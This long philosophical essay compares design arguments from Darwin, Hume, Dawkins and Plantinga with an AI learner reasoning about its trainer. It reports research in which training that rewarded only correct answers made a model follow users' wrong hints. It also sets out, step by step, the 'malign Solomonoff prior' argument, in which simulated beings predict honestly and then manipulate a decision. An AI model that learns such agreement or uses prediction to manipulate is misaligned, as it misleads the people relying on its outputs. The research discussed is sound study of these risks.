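Darwin admitted that it seems absurd to suppose that selection formed the eye, but he argued that the difficulty disappears if a series of eyes, each useful to its owner, leads from a very simple one to a complex one. He pointed to living animals with intermediate eyes. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long such a series would take in *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994). They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a layer of dark pigment. The patch sinks into a cup, its mouth narrows, and part of the clear filling becomes denser and forms a lens. Reaching an eye like a fish's took 1,829 changes of 1% in some length,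 angle or density, each of which lets the eye resolve finer detail.

To convert steps into generations, they used a standard formula from breeding with deliberately cautious values. They assumed that half of the variation in a trait was heritable, that the typical spread was 1% of the average, and that selection was very weak, with an intensity of 0.01. The change per generation is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.005%. The 1,829 steps of 1% compound to a total change of about 80 million-fold, which takes some 364,000 generations at that rate. For a small sea animal that breeds once a year, this is under half a million years.

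Dawkins later described this work as a computer simulation, a mistake that the critic David Berlinski emphasized. Nilsson and Pelger had worked out a path by hand and calculated its length. They also assumed that light-sensitive cells already existed, along with the nerves and brain needed to use a sharper image. So the paper does not show that eyes did evolve this way, but it does answer one objection, that the gradual route has no useful intermediate stages or would take too long. Each step in the path only has to improve eyesight, with no finished eye set as the target.

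Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami ran an actual process of selection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). Their platform, Avida, holds a population of short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processing time. The ancestral program could do nothing useful except copy itself. Programs that performed any of nine logical operations on numbers received extra processing time, which let them reproduce faster. The hardest operation was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they match. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

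EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, the experimenters rewarded only EQU, and it never appeared. EQU depended on simpler functions, although no particular one was essential. One successful line of descent included 111 changes. Eighteen of these made the program worse off at the time, and at least one of those was necessary for EQU to evolve. In the eye model, by contrast, every change is an improvement.

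The usual objection is that the experimenters provided the steps toward EQU by deciding which operations to reward and by how much. They did, and the populations with no reward for the simpler operations show how much this mattered. But nobody wrote the programs that solved EQU, and different populations solved it in different ways. The experiment is strong evidence that complex working structure can arise without a designer of that structure, but not that the standard for success can arise without one, because four people set that standard.

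### The breeder's part

Darwin's introduction to selection has the same mixture. The *Origin* opens with domestic breeding, and above all with pigeons. The pouter inflates an enormous crop, and the fantail has thirty or even forty tail feathers where other pigeons have twelve or fourteen. Darwin argued that all the breeds descend from the wild rock pigeon, and that fanciers produced them by choosing which birds to breed from. The fanciers could not create a variation on demand, so they had to wait for one to appear and then preserve it by breeding from the birds that had it.

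Many breeders changed their breeds without intending to. Darwin describes two flocks of Leicester sheep, both bred from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Neither owner had mixed in other blood, but the flocks ended up looking like quite different varieties. Each owner had a standard for choosing the best animals to keep but no plan for the breed, which changed as a by-product. Darwin called this unconscious selection.

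Some of Darwin's readers thought that a designer might be responsible for natural selection in the same way. Asa Gray, a Harvard botanist and Darwin's leading ally in America, argued in 1860 that the theory left the case for design about as strong as it had been. Even when we know the mechanism that produced something, someone may still have meant the mechanism to produce it. Darwin liked Gray's essays enough to help pay for a pamphlet edition. But Gray went further and advised him to suppose that "variation has been led along certain beneficial lines", so that the useful differences appeared because God intended them.

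Darwin rejected the view that God designed variations for a purpose at the end of *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868). He compared variations to stones that have fallen from a cliff and that a builder uses for a house. Natural laws determined each stone's shape, but not for the sake of the house. He also asked whether God made pigeons' tails vary so that fanciers could have fantails, or made dogs vary so that people could breed them to torment bulls. If we don't believe that, Darwin saw no reason to believe that God designed variations in the wild.

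This is a strong reply to the claim about guided variation, but it doesn't affect Gray's more modest claim, because a breeder doesn't need to guide variation. Pigeon fanciers produced fantails from unguided differences by acting on a preference for long enough.

A learner therefore has to explain both its own structure (why its weights compute what they do, and why they do it well) and the standard that selected that structure. Gradient descent explains the structure, because its small adjustments build up working machinery that nobody planned. *AI is found, not designed*, by Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, makes this point by saying that engineers build the process that searches for a mind, and the search finds one. So if the example learner inspected its own weights and found a neat mechanism for judging whether a molecule fits, it would be wrong to conclude, as Paley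 did about the eye, that somebody designed the mechanism, even though the learner does have a trainer.

Elmore also calls natural selection and gradient descent basically the same process, which is true only with qualifications. Both proceed by small local improvements, without foresight. But natural selection needs a population of variants, whereas gradient descent calculates how to adjust a single set of weights. Training by reward is more like breeding, since the learner produces a batch of different attempts and training makes the better ones more probable. It is also much less clear what gets selected inside a network than in pigeon breeding. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes starting with a Darwinian picture in which the units of selection are circuits, the parts of a network that perform particular computations. The essay concludes that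 this picture assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is where one circuit ends and another begins.

### Which traits does training make common?

Researchers have recently begun to measure selection during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning (training by reward). Researchers at the safety organisations Apollo Research and Redwood Research and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the paper and verified the framework in tests across several training pipelines. They want to find the pressures that make bad behaviour more common, so that developers can deal with the cause, and to measure what training favours instead of arguing about what it ought to favour.

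A month earlier, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, had approached the same question with an equation from evolutionary biology. The geneticist George Price published it in 1970 as an account of how a population's average for some trait, such as height, shifts between generations. For a learner, the population consists of all the answers it might give, each with its probability. Give each answer a trait score s, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait level, T, is then

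ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

E is the average over the answers the learner would have given before the step, and Δs is any change in a given answer's trait score. The covariance Cov(ω, s) equals E[ω × s] − E[ω] × E[s]. It is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability.

The derivation starts with the new average, which is E[ω × (s + Δs)] because multiplying by ω turns old probabilities into new ones. Probabilities always add up to 1, so ω averages 1, and the old average, E[s], equals E[ω] × E[s]. Subtracting the old average from the new one leaves the covariance of ω and s plus E[ω × Δs]. For a trait visible in the answer, Δs is zero. For example, an answer that agrees with the user does so whichever version of the learner wrote it. In biology, the second term accounts for mutation, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves that average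 fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

Suppose that half of the example learner's proposed molecules contain a ring of six carbon atoms. After a training step, each molecule with the ring is 1.2 times as probable as before, and each one without it is 0.8 times as probable. The average of ω × s is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the product of the averages is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the covariance is 0.1. The share of molecules with the ring therefore rises from 50% to 60%. The equation holds even if the reward is not defined in terms of rings. Rings might have become more common only because molecules with them happened to fit this month's proteins.

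Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They first tested it on a small artificial learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, which let them calculate everything exactly. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of the answers. A trait that correlated positively with quality became more common and one that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward was the same in both cases.

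They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. Each prompt included a hint about what another person had suggested, and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After training, they tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong ones. With four options, a random hint would have been right a quarter of the time, so following hints was a useful shortcut in these runs. The covariance, estimated from samples of the models' answers, closely tracked the measured change.

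The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so no experiment could have refuted it. These experiments show that a manageable number of samples can estimate the terms well. The equation can describe a step only after it has happened, because ω compares the model before and after the step. A forecast therefore needs another source for ω. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides one with a formula in which a behaviour's growth depends on its advantage under the reward and on how common it already is. If π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, the growth of its log-odds is proportional to π × (1 − π), which is 0.25 when π is 0.5 and about 0.01 when π is 0.01. With the same advantage, the log-odds of a behaviour found in half of all attempts grow about 25 times as fast as those of a behaviour found in one in a hundred. The report found that starting prevalence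 and advantage together predicted how behaviours would change better than prevalence alone.

A learner should therefore be wary of inferring its trainer's wishes from its own habits. The model in the arithmetic experiment now agrees with people nearly every time, but its trainers rewarded only correct answers. If it had inferred that they wanted agreement, it would have been wrong. Darwin similarly warned breeders that anyone who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts unintentionally. Someone who inferred a pigeon fancier's tastes from a fantail's whole body would include many features that changed only as a side effect of selection for the tail.

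Even a tendency to think about rewards could be a product of selection. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that when training tasks are varied enough, reasoning about how to get reward can win out over habits suited to particular tasks, even if it starts out very rare. A learner that noticed itself thinking about what scores well would then have some reason to believe that a scoring rule applies across many different tasks, but it would need further evidence to conclude that anyone had chosen the rule.

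### Is there a standard beyond survival?

Everything that selection has produced is a survivor, so a learner can't tell whether it has a breeder from the fact that its habits have lasted. It has to ask what their survival depended on. Darwin noticed that domestic breeds, unlike wild species, show adaptations to human use or fancy, which may do the animal itself no good. The short-faced tumbler pigeon has such a small beak that many chicks die because they can't break out of the egg, and fanciers have to help them hatch. In the wild that beak would soon disappear. Darwin said that a structure formed solely for the good of another species would destroy his theory, because natural selection could not have produced it.

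This also answers Cleanthes's point about camels. A camel's hump stores fat for the camel, so its convenience to travellers is no sign that anyone intended it. The tumbler pigeon's beak is much better evidence of intent, because it is hard to explain without the fancier.

A learner could look for traits like the beak. Suppose the example learner has two habits. Its short calculations always finish and earn a reward of 0.6. Its long ones earn 0.9, but one in ten runs out of memory and earns nothing. The short habit should spread if only finishing matters, but the long habit should spread if the reward matters, because it earns 0.81 on average. If the learner's record shows long calculations becoming more common despite the crashes, the learner has evidence of a standard beyond keeping itself running. If that standard also concerns how molecules fit proteins, which makes no difference to the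 learner's own working, then the beneficiary is probably outside the learner.

But something can benefit from a trait, and even select for it, without having a mind. Gall wasps cause oak trees to grow elaborate chambers that shelter and feed the wasps' larvae, and the tree gets nothing from them. This is consistent with Darwin's principle, because selection on the wasps explains the chambers, but an oak that could reason would be wrong to take them as a sign of intention. Leafcutter ants are more like breeders. They and their ancestors have farmed fungus for tens of millions of years, and the fungus now grows swollen, nutritious tips that the ants eat. A fungus that could reason might correctly infer from those tips that it lived in the service of something else, but it would be wrong to infer that its keepers had thought about what they wanted from it.

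## Does a designer need explaining, and how probable is one in advance?

If the fungus explained its swollen tips by a keeper, it would have to explain the keeper too, and the keeper, an ant, is much more intricate than the fungus. Philo raises this difficulty for Cleanthes in Part IV of the *Dialogues*. Cleanthes explains the order of the world by a plan in God's mind. Philo replies that a plan is also an orderly arrangement of ideas, so if order needs a designer, the plan needs one too.

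### Philo's regress

In Hume's text, Philo argues that we have no grounds for treating ideas and matter differently. He compares a divine mind to our own, and a world to a plant or an animal's body, because these are the nearest things we know. Thought, he says, depends on at least as many delicate causes as a body does, since it varies with age, weather, food, company and books. Ideas sometimes fall into order without any known cause, but so does matter whenever a seed grows. Minds can also lose their order through madness, and bodies through decay.

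Cleanthes could trace God's plan to an earlier plan, and so on without end, or he could stop at God's mind and say that its ideas fall into order by their own nature. Philo replies that the same answer would work for matter, so we could have stopped at the material world. He compares this answer to the old doctrine that bread nourishes us by its "nutritive faculty", which only disguised ignorance.

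Cleanthes replies that in ordinary life we can give the cause of an event without knowing the cause of that cause. "I have found a Deity; and here I stop my enquiry", he says. He is right about ordinary explanations. A doctor who traces an outbreak to a dirty well has explained the outbreak, even if nobody knows how the well became dirty.

Philo accepts this, up to a point. He thinks scientists may stop at a cause they can't explain if it is more general than its effects, as gravity is more general than the tides. He objects to explaining one particular thing by another that is just as mysterious. The example learner gains nothing by supposing that its puzzles come from "something that sends exactly these puzzles". But if it supposes a trainer who wants medicines for one kind of animal, that single assumption could explain which proteins turn up and which molecules score well.

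Earlier in Part IV, Demea describes a God whose mind has no parts or succession of thoughts. That would stop the regress, because such a mind contains no arrangement to explain. But Cleanthes says that a mind without distinct, successive thoughts is no mind at all. His objection creates a problem for the defender of design, because a mind that can plan a world seems to need the order that Philo asks about.

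### Dawkins's improbable designer

In *The God Delusion* (2006), Dawkins made the regress into an argument about probability. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had compared the chance origin of life to a hurricane assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. Dawkins called God "the Ultimate Boeing 747". However improbable the thing we want to explain, he wrote in a passage that *Atheistic Teleological Arguments, Part 6* quotes, "the designer himself has got to be at least as improbable". *Atheistic Teleological Arguments, Part 5* reconstructs the argument in numbered steps, which come to roughly this:

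1. If God exists, God designed the complex things in nature, and nothing outside God explains God.
2. A designer is at least as complex as what it designs.
3. It is very improbable that anything so complex exists with no outside explanation.
4. So it is very improbable that God exists.

The argument depends on God being both complex and without an outside explanation. Dawkins (2006), in *Why There Almost Certainly Is No God*, accepts design as a short-term explanation of organised complexity. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel once speculated that aliens seeded the Earth with bacteria from a rocket, and Dawkins objects only that the aliens would still need explaining and must have evolved from something simpler. He thinks intelligence comes late in a universe's history, as the product of a long gradual process, so it can't have been there at the start.

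In *The Dawkins Confusion*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagines explorers who find what look like tractors on a distant planet. Their leader infers that intelligent beings built them. A first-year philosophy student objects that this explains nothing, because the builders would have to be at least as complex as the tractors. Plantinga thinks the student is plainly wrong, because the explorers only want to explain the tractors, not organised complexity in general. He adds that every view leaves something unexplained, and that materialists have no explanation for the existence of elementary particles.

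This is a good answer to the objection that a designer explains nothing until we have explained the designer. It answers Dawkins's third step less well. The explorers know that at least one planet has produced engineers, so they have some reason to think another might have, but nobody has comparable evidence about unexplained minds.

Plantinga also argues that, according to classical theism, God exists necessarily, so the probability of God's existence is 1. But a reasoner can be uncertain about necessary truths. Every digit of pi is necessary, for example, yet we should give a digit that nobody has calculated about a one in ten chance of being 7. Plantinga is right that Dawkins needs an argument against a necessary God, but without one, the probability is unsettled rather than 1.

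### Is God simple?

Plantinga's other reply is that God is not complex. God is simple, according to Thomas Aquinas and much of classical theology. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins defined a complex thing as one whose parts are arranged in a way unlikely to have arisen by chance. Plantinga argues that God is a spirit and has no parts, so God isn't complex by that definition. This is a fair objection to the definition, but Philo's difficulty was about ideas, and it applies even to an immaterial mind, because a plan that distinguishes a beetle from a whale contains information whatever it is stored in.

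The English philosopher Richard Swinburne gives a fuller defence in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (2010). He says that when two theories of equal scope predict the evidence equally well, the simpler is more probable. By his account, a theory is simpler if it has fewer things in it, fewer kinds of property and simpler mathematical relations between them. Suppose we find three pages of a connected argument in similar handwriting. We assume that one person wrote them, not that three people with similar handwriting thought of the same argument and a different page of each copy survived.

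He then argues that having no limit is simpler than having a particular one. In Newton's theory, every particle attracts every other, however far apart they are, and a law that stopped at some exact distance would be more complicated. Similarly, a person with unlimited power is simpler than one with a large but finite amount. Swinburne's God is everlastingly omnipotent and has no non-rational desires, and the other divine attributes follow from these. Swinburne compares God's beliefs to what we take in all at once when we look at a scene, rather than to a collection of separate items.

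Miller's *Is theism a simple hypothesis?* (2015) surveys objections to the claim that infinite degrees of a property are simpler than large finite ones. Swinburne's own account suggests a further difficulty, because he says that God usually has no single best option and could just as well have made Uranus rotate the other way. If so, the hypothesis of God does not predict how Uranus rotates. A complete account of the world has to add this and countless other details, so it may be long even if the cause it starts from is simple.

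Swinburne's preference for unlimited powers would also mislead the example learner. The learner would favour one omnipotent trainer over a team with a budget and a deadline, although its trainer is actually such a team.

### Measuring complexity in bits

Swinburne counts things and properties, and it is often unclear how to count them. Computer scientists have a more exact measure, Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program that prints "01" half a million times. A million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of flips, because there aren't enough short programs. Only 2^(n−10) − 1 binary programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of n bits can have a program more than ten bits shorter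 than the string.

In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a simplicity prior, a rule that gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions more probability in advance. Each hypothesis is a program that produces data, and a program of n bits gets a weight of 2^−n, which is the chance of spelling it out with n coin flips. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for the weight of some observed data x:

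M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p), over every program p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. No program may be the beginning of a longer one, so the weights add up to at most 1. To predict the next symbol, we compare the weights of the programs that fit the data so far. Suppose only two programs fit, one of 10 bits that prints a 1 next and one of 12 bits that prints a 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of a 1.

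If a program of n bits produces the whole stream, M(x) never falls below 2^−n, however much of the stream has arrived. Each time the predictor gives a probability of one half or less to the symbol that comes next, M(x) falls by at least half. That can happen at most n times, so a stream with a short program soon becomes predictable.

Nobody can compute M exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever print the right output. We can only get closer to M by running more programs for longer.

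The result also depends on the programming language. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of Python in which programmers have to type every character of a command ten times. Even so, a long program would be only slightly longer in it, because a programmer could type one short command that way to run ordinary Python and then carry on as usual. In general, if c is the length of an interpreter for language B written in language A, then

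K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The constant c is the same for all data. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists therefore treat the choice of language as mostly unimportant and prove only theorems that hold for all universal machines, which can run every other machine's programs. That is reasonable with plenty of data, but if two hypotheses differ by 100 bits and c is 200, changing the language could reverse their order.

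*The Wrong Razor* (2026) proves that, for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that rules nothing out is a simplicity prior in some language, to within a factor of two. We can give each hypothesis with probability p a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up. A standard theorem guarantees enough codewords of these lengths, and the resulting weight is between p/2 and p. A believer could therefore choose a language in which the name for "God" is one bit long, and an atheist could choose one in which it is a thousand bits long. Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, concludes that there is no truly universal prior, and that any prior expresses assumptions we cannot justify absolutely.

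Defenders usually reply that different versions of the prior come to agree as data accumulate, and that we can approximate them with programs we can run. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the second reply undermines the first, because the computable approximations do not always come to agree. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that people agree on one minimal reference machine and openly add their different background knowledge to it. That would make disagreements easier to find, though a learner on its own has nobody with whom to agree on a machine.

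### How many bits does a trainer take?

A program can produce a complicated thing without containing a description of it. For example, to specify a particular brain, a program could list every cell, or it could run the laws of physics from a simple beginning and say where and when to look. So

K(designer) ≤ K(laws and starting conditions) + K(location) + a small constant

The location matters because a short program can print every possible book, but the directions for finding *Hamlet* among them would be about as long as the shortest description of the play.

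Dawkins's second step now has an exact counterpart. If running a designer produces an object, the object's complexity can't exceed the designer's by more than a small constant, so in this sense a designer is at least as complex as its product. But the same is true of any process that fully determines the product, including a mindless one, so this can't be a reason to prefer the mindless process.

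Suppose the example learner has received 100 puzzles and compares two programs that would each output the whole stream. The figures are invented. The first program is a mechanical rule for generating puzzles, with a list of corrections where the rule goes wrong, and it takes 1,000 bits. The second runs simple laws that eventually give rise to trainers (500 bits), locates this stream among everything those laws produce (300 bits) and fills in the remaining details (100 bits), for a total of 900 bits. The prior odds in favour of the trainer are 2^−900 to 2^−1,000, or 2^100 to 1, about 10^30 to 1.

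Small changes reverse this result:

| Change | Mechanical rule | Trainer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 bits | 500 + 300 + 100 = 900 bits | Trainer ahead by 2^100 |
| Stream is harder to locate | 1,000 bits | 500 + 450 + 100 = 1,050 bits | Rule ahead by 2^50 |
| Learner finds a shorter rule | 880 bits | 900 bits | Rule ahead by 2^20 |

The number of puzzles matters too. Suppose the rule takes 500 bits and needs 5 bits of corrections per puzzle, while the trainer hypothesis takes 800 bits but needs only 1 bit per puzzle, because a trainer's purpose predicts more of what each puzzle contains. After 100 puzzles the totals are 1,000 and 900, as before. After 50 puzzles they are 750 and 850, so the rule is favored by a factor of 2^100, and at 75 they are equal. A learner could therefore be right to dismiss a trainer early in its training and to believe in one later.

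A learner can't look these figures up, because any program that works gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, but there is no general way to show that nothing shorter exists. The 880-bit rule in the table might exist without the learner ever finding it. So measuring explanations in bits doesn't remove Paley's difficulty, that the best explanation may be one nobody has thought of. The figures for a trainer are even harder to estimate, since nobody knows how short a set of laws can be and still lead to living things that train machines. The calculation does show that something intelligent can have a high prior probability, provided that something simple leads to it.

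### Worlds whose inhabitants try to influence the prior

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used this point in 2016 to argue that the Solomonoff prior has a strange defect. The prior depends on how long a program is, not how long it takes to run, so a short program that simulates an entire universe gets a good deal of weight. Some of those universes will contain intelligent life. In Xu's account, the argument then runs as follows:

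1. Inhabitants of a simple universe work out that it is simple, and that short programs would read data from certain easily specified places in it.
2. They also work out that people in other universes might use the prior to make important decisions.
3. They simulate those people and put accurate predictions of what they will observe in the easily specified places.
4. Programs that read from those places predict well, so they keep their weight as data come in.
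5. At a decisive moment, the inhabitants change the predictions to steer the decision.

Xu guesses that a universe with such inhabitants would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify. One of his reference points is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many neighbours they have, which programmers have written in as few as 6 bytes. But he estimates that identifying one important decision takes a million bytes or more. An ordinary program has to specify where in the universe its data come from, but the manipulators can search for the important places without making the program longer. If one place in a quadrillion matters, considering only the places that matter saves about 50 bits.

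Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts honestly, because the cheating follows from what the inhabitants want and doesn't have to be written into the program. Manipulators with different aims might cancel out, but weight falls so steeply with program length that one very simple universe could outweigh the rest.

A more serious problem is that the prior is uncomputable. The writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, points out that beings inside a program can't compute it, so they can't exactly simulate anyone who uses it. They could still simulate people who use an approximation. Damini Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a wider class of hypotheses that includes everything computable from the predictor's own predictions. Beings in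 such a hypothesis could consult the predictor they wanted to influence, so uncomputability would not protect it.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) describes how conversations with other researchers persuaded Wyeth, who used to think that the argument failed. Wyeth had reasoned that if the prior gives weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation, then perhaps we should too, and nobody is attacking anything. But we know that whatever makes predictions about our universe is part of it, and Solomonoff induction doesn't assume this. It treats data from a robot's camera as no more likely in advance than data from inside a star or a dust cloud. Manipulators care only about places where someone makes decisions, so their hypothesis gets an advantage that it wouldn't have if the prior already favoured data received by a decision-maker.

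Wyeth still doubts that the argument works in practice. The manipulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life quickly and have enormous computing power to spare, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes. The hypothesis that they interfere also becomes less probable each time a likely moment for interference passes and nothing happens. Some of Wyeth's readers discussed limiting how long programs may run, which would exclude most simulated universes but probably our own as well.

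The argument remains a conjecture about mathematical objects that nobody can run. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that it doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction, which would make repairing the prior less useful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops agents that use a Solomonoff prior and model themselves as part of their environment, the assumption Wyeth found missing.

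Wyeth compares it to an argument for God: I was unlikely to be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes an interest in me, and I had better do what it wants. Most people would think this a poor reason for belief, but much of the conclusion is true for a learner in training, because somebody does choose its inputs and does care how it responds. A prior that favours worlds containing such people would be less of a defect for the example learner than for a camera pointed at the sky. But it would also give weight to trainers who have behaved normally so far and plan to deceive the learner tomorrow, and the learner could not yet use its record to distinguish them from the real trainer.

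### A trainer with natural causes

The regress is a much smaller problem for a trainer than for God. The example learner's trainer consists of people, who had parents and belong to a species that arose through cumulative selection. If the trainer used another AI system to write some of the puzzles, that adds a step to the regress but doesn't make it endless. Dawkins's argument doesn't apply either, since his third step is about complex things with no outside explanation. The trainer is in the same position as Crick and Orgel's aliens, whom Dawkins rejected only as an ultimate explanation.

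But the learner doesn't know any of this about its trainer. Plantinga's explorers had seen engineers on their own planet, but the learner has never come across a process that makes minds, unless it counts its own training. If it wonders whether its trainer is a finite creature or an unexplained mind, the regress gives it some reason to favour the finite creature, which simple laws might produce, though it can't conclude from this that any such creatures exist.

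Many of the proteins in its puzzles come in families whose members differ only slightly, and after seeing thousands of them, the learner might guess that they were imperfect copies of common ancestors. That would give it evidence, from chemistry alone, of a process that builds complicated things out of simpler ones. Describing the laws in its trainer hypothesis would also take fewer extra bits, because the learner already needs most of the same chemistry to account for the proteins. It would still have to find out whether that process had ever produced anything that could set a puzzle.

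## What do flaws, waste and suffering reveal about a designer's purposes?

Even a learner that was sure it had a trainer would know very little about that trainer. Good puzzles would not help much, since many different trainers could have made them, but a bad one might show where the trainer's knowledge, time or interest ran out. In Part V of the *Dialogues*, Philo similarly treats the world's faults as evidence about its maker, to embarrass Cleanthes, who has just agreed that God's mind resembles a human one, and that the closer the resemblance, the better.

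### Philo's alternative gods

Philo argues that if we infer a cause only from its effects, we have no right to call it infinite, because the effects we see are finite. We have no right to call it perfect either. If we already knew that the maker was perfect, we could attribute apparent faults in the work to the limits of human understanding, but with only the work to go by, we must count them as faults. We also can't tell how serious they are, because we have no other worlds for comparison, just as a peasant who had heard no poem but the *Aeneid* could not call it faultless or say where it ranked.

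Hume then has Philo list other makers who would fit the evidence as well as Cleanthes's God does. The world might be the first attempt of an infant deity who abandoned it in shame. It might be the work of a minor deity whose superiors laugh at the result, or of an aging deity who has since died and left the world to run on. Several gods might also have made it together. Philo compares this last possibility to a scale with one pan hidden. When the visible pan rises, we can infer that there is a weight in the other, but not whether it is one object or several.

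Cleanthes says these suppositions please him because they all still include a designer. He is right that faults don't count against design as such, since a watch that keeps bad time still had a maker. But he also calls the presence of a designer a sufficient foundation for religion, and in Part X he admits there is little point in establishing God's intelligence while God's goodness remains in doubt.

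The makers Philo proposes would probably leave different faults, though he doubts that anything in nature could decide between one god and several. Several makers might leave parts that fit badly where one maker's work met another's, and if a lone maker had died, nobody would repair anything. These differences are hard for us to use because we have only one world and have observed it only briefly. A learner that receives thousands of puzzles over a long period has a better chance of using such differences to infer who trained it.

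### Four hypotheses about goodness

In Part X, Philo repeats Epicurus's old questions. If God wants to prevent evil but can't, God lacks power. If God can but doesn't want to, God is malevolent. If God both can and wants to, where does evil come from? Philo grants that nature seems to have a purpose, but the only one he can find is to preserve individuals and continue the species. He sees no machinery in animals that exists merely to give them pleasure.

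Cleanthes answers that Philo exaggerates, and that we get a hundred enjoyments for every vexation. Philo replies that pain is often far more intense than pleasure, and that even a surplus of happiness is not what we would expect from unlimited power and goodness. He then concedes that misery may be compatible with a perfect God, but says this is not enough for Cleanthes, who wants to infer God's goodness from a world that contains both happiness and misery.

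At the start of Part XI, Cleanthes retreats to a God of finite power, whose benevolence, "limited by necessity", might produce a world like ours. Philo asks him to imagine a creature of very limited intelligence who has good reason, before seeing the world, to believe that a good and powerful being made it. This creature would find the world disappointing, but could keep its belief and blame its own ignorance. A second creature has no such assurance and must form its opinion from what it sees, so it cannot use its ignorance as a reason to infer that the maker is good.

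Bayes' rule gives the same result. Suppose the misery in the world is 20 times as probable with an indifferent maker as with a good one. A creature that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a good maker still has odds of 50 to 1 in favour, while one that began with even odds now has odds of 20 to 1 against.

Philo also compares the world to a noisy, confusing and dark house that gets far too hot and far too cold. Even if the architect proved that changing any one door or window would make things worse, we would still blame him, because a skilled and well-meaning architect could have planned the whole house better.

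Hume lets Philo name four features of the world that produce most of its misery:

1. Animals act to escape pain, when a drop in pleasure might have moved them just as well.
2. General laws run the world, and nobody steps in when they do harm. One slightly higher wave could have drowned Caesar, and no one would have noticed a miracle.
3. Nature gives each species barely enough ability to survive. Philo asks only that people be naturally more hard-working.
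4. The workmanship is inexact, so that useful winds become hurricanes and there is too much rain or too little.

He allows that all four might be unavoidable for reasons we don't know. On the third, he understates the waste because he believes no species has ever died out. Fossils have since shown that most species have died out.

Philo considers four hypotheses about the source of the world: it is perfectly good, perfectly malicious, divided between good and evil powers, or neither good nor malicious. The world's mixture of good and ill can't establish either of the first two, and its steady, uniform laws count against the third. Philo concludes that the fourth is by far the most probable, and that the source of things is as indifferent between good and ill as between heat and cold.

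The list omits the hypothesis Cleanthes has just proposed, a well-meaning maker with limited power, who might well produce mixed results. Philo has already replied that such a maker would have done better to create fewer animals and equip them properly. This is a reasonable complaint but hardly a refutation, since people who mean well often start more than they can finish. A learner should take the omitted hypothesis most seriously, because its trainer has limited resources.

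### Wasps, pandas and a detour

Darwin raised the same difficulty in a letter to Asa Gray of 22 May 1860. Ichneumonid wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the larvae eat from the inside. Darwin could not persuade himself that a good and all-powerful God had intended this, or had intended cats to play with mice. He therefore saw no need to believe that anyone had expressly designed the eye.

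But Darwin couldn't believe that the universe was the result of "brute force" either. He was inclined to think that someone had designed the laws and left the details, good and bad, to something like chance. This did not satisfy him, and he said that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton. His compromise fits a trainer rather well, because a trainer who writes a rule for generating puzzles has intentions about the rule but may never have thought about any particular puzzle. It fits God less well because, as Darwin noted, an omniscient lawmaker would have foreseen every consequence.

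The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used bad design as an argument for evolution in *The Panda's Thumb* (1980). A panda has the usual five digits plus an enlarged wrist bone that looks like a thumb, which it uses to strip bamboo. Nelson (1996), a defender of intelligent design, quotes Gould's conclusion that such oddities are "paths that a sensible God would never tread" but that a natural process, constrained by its history, has to follow.

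Gould meant that the panda's thumb is makeshift, not that it works badly. The blog post *Intelligent Design for Dummies, Part 2* (The Panda's Thumb, 2024) points out that he was amazed at how dexterous pandas were. Similarly, a knife ground from an old file may cut well, but the marks on the blade still show that it used to be a file.

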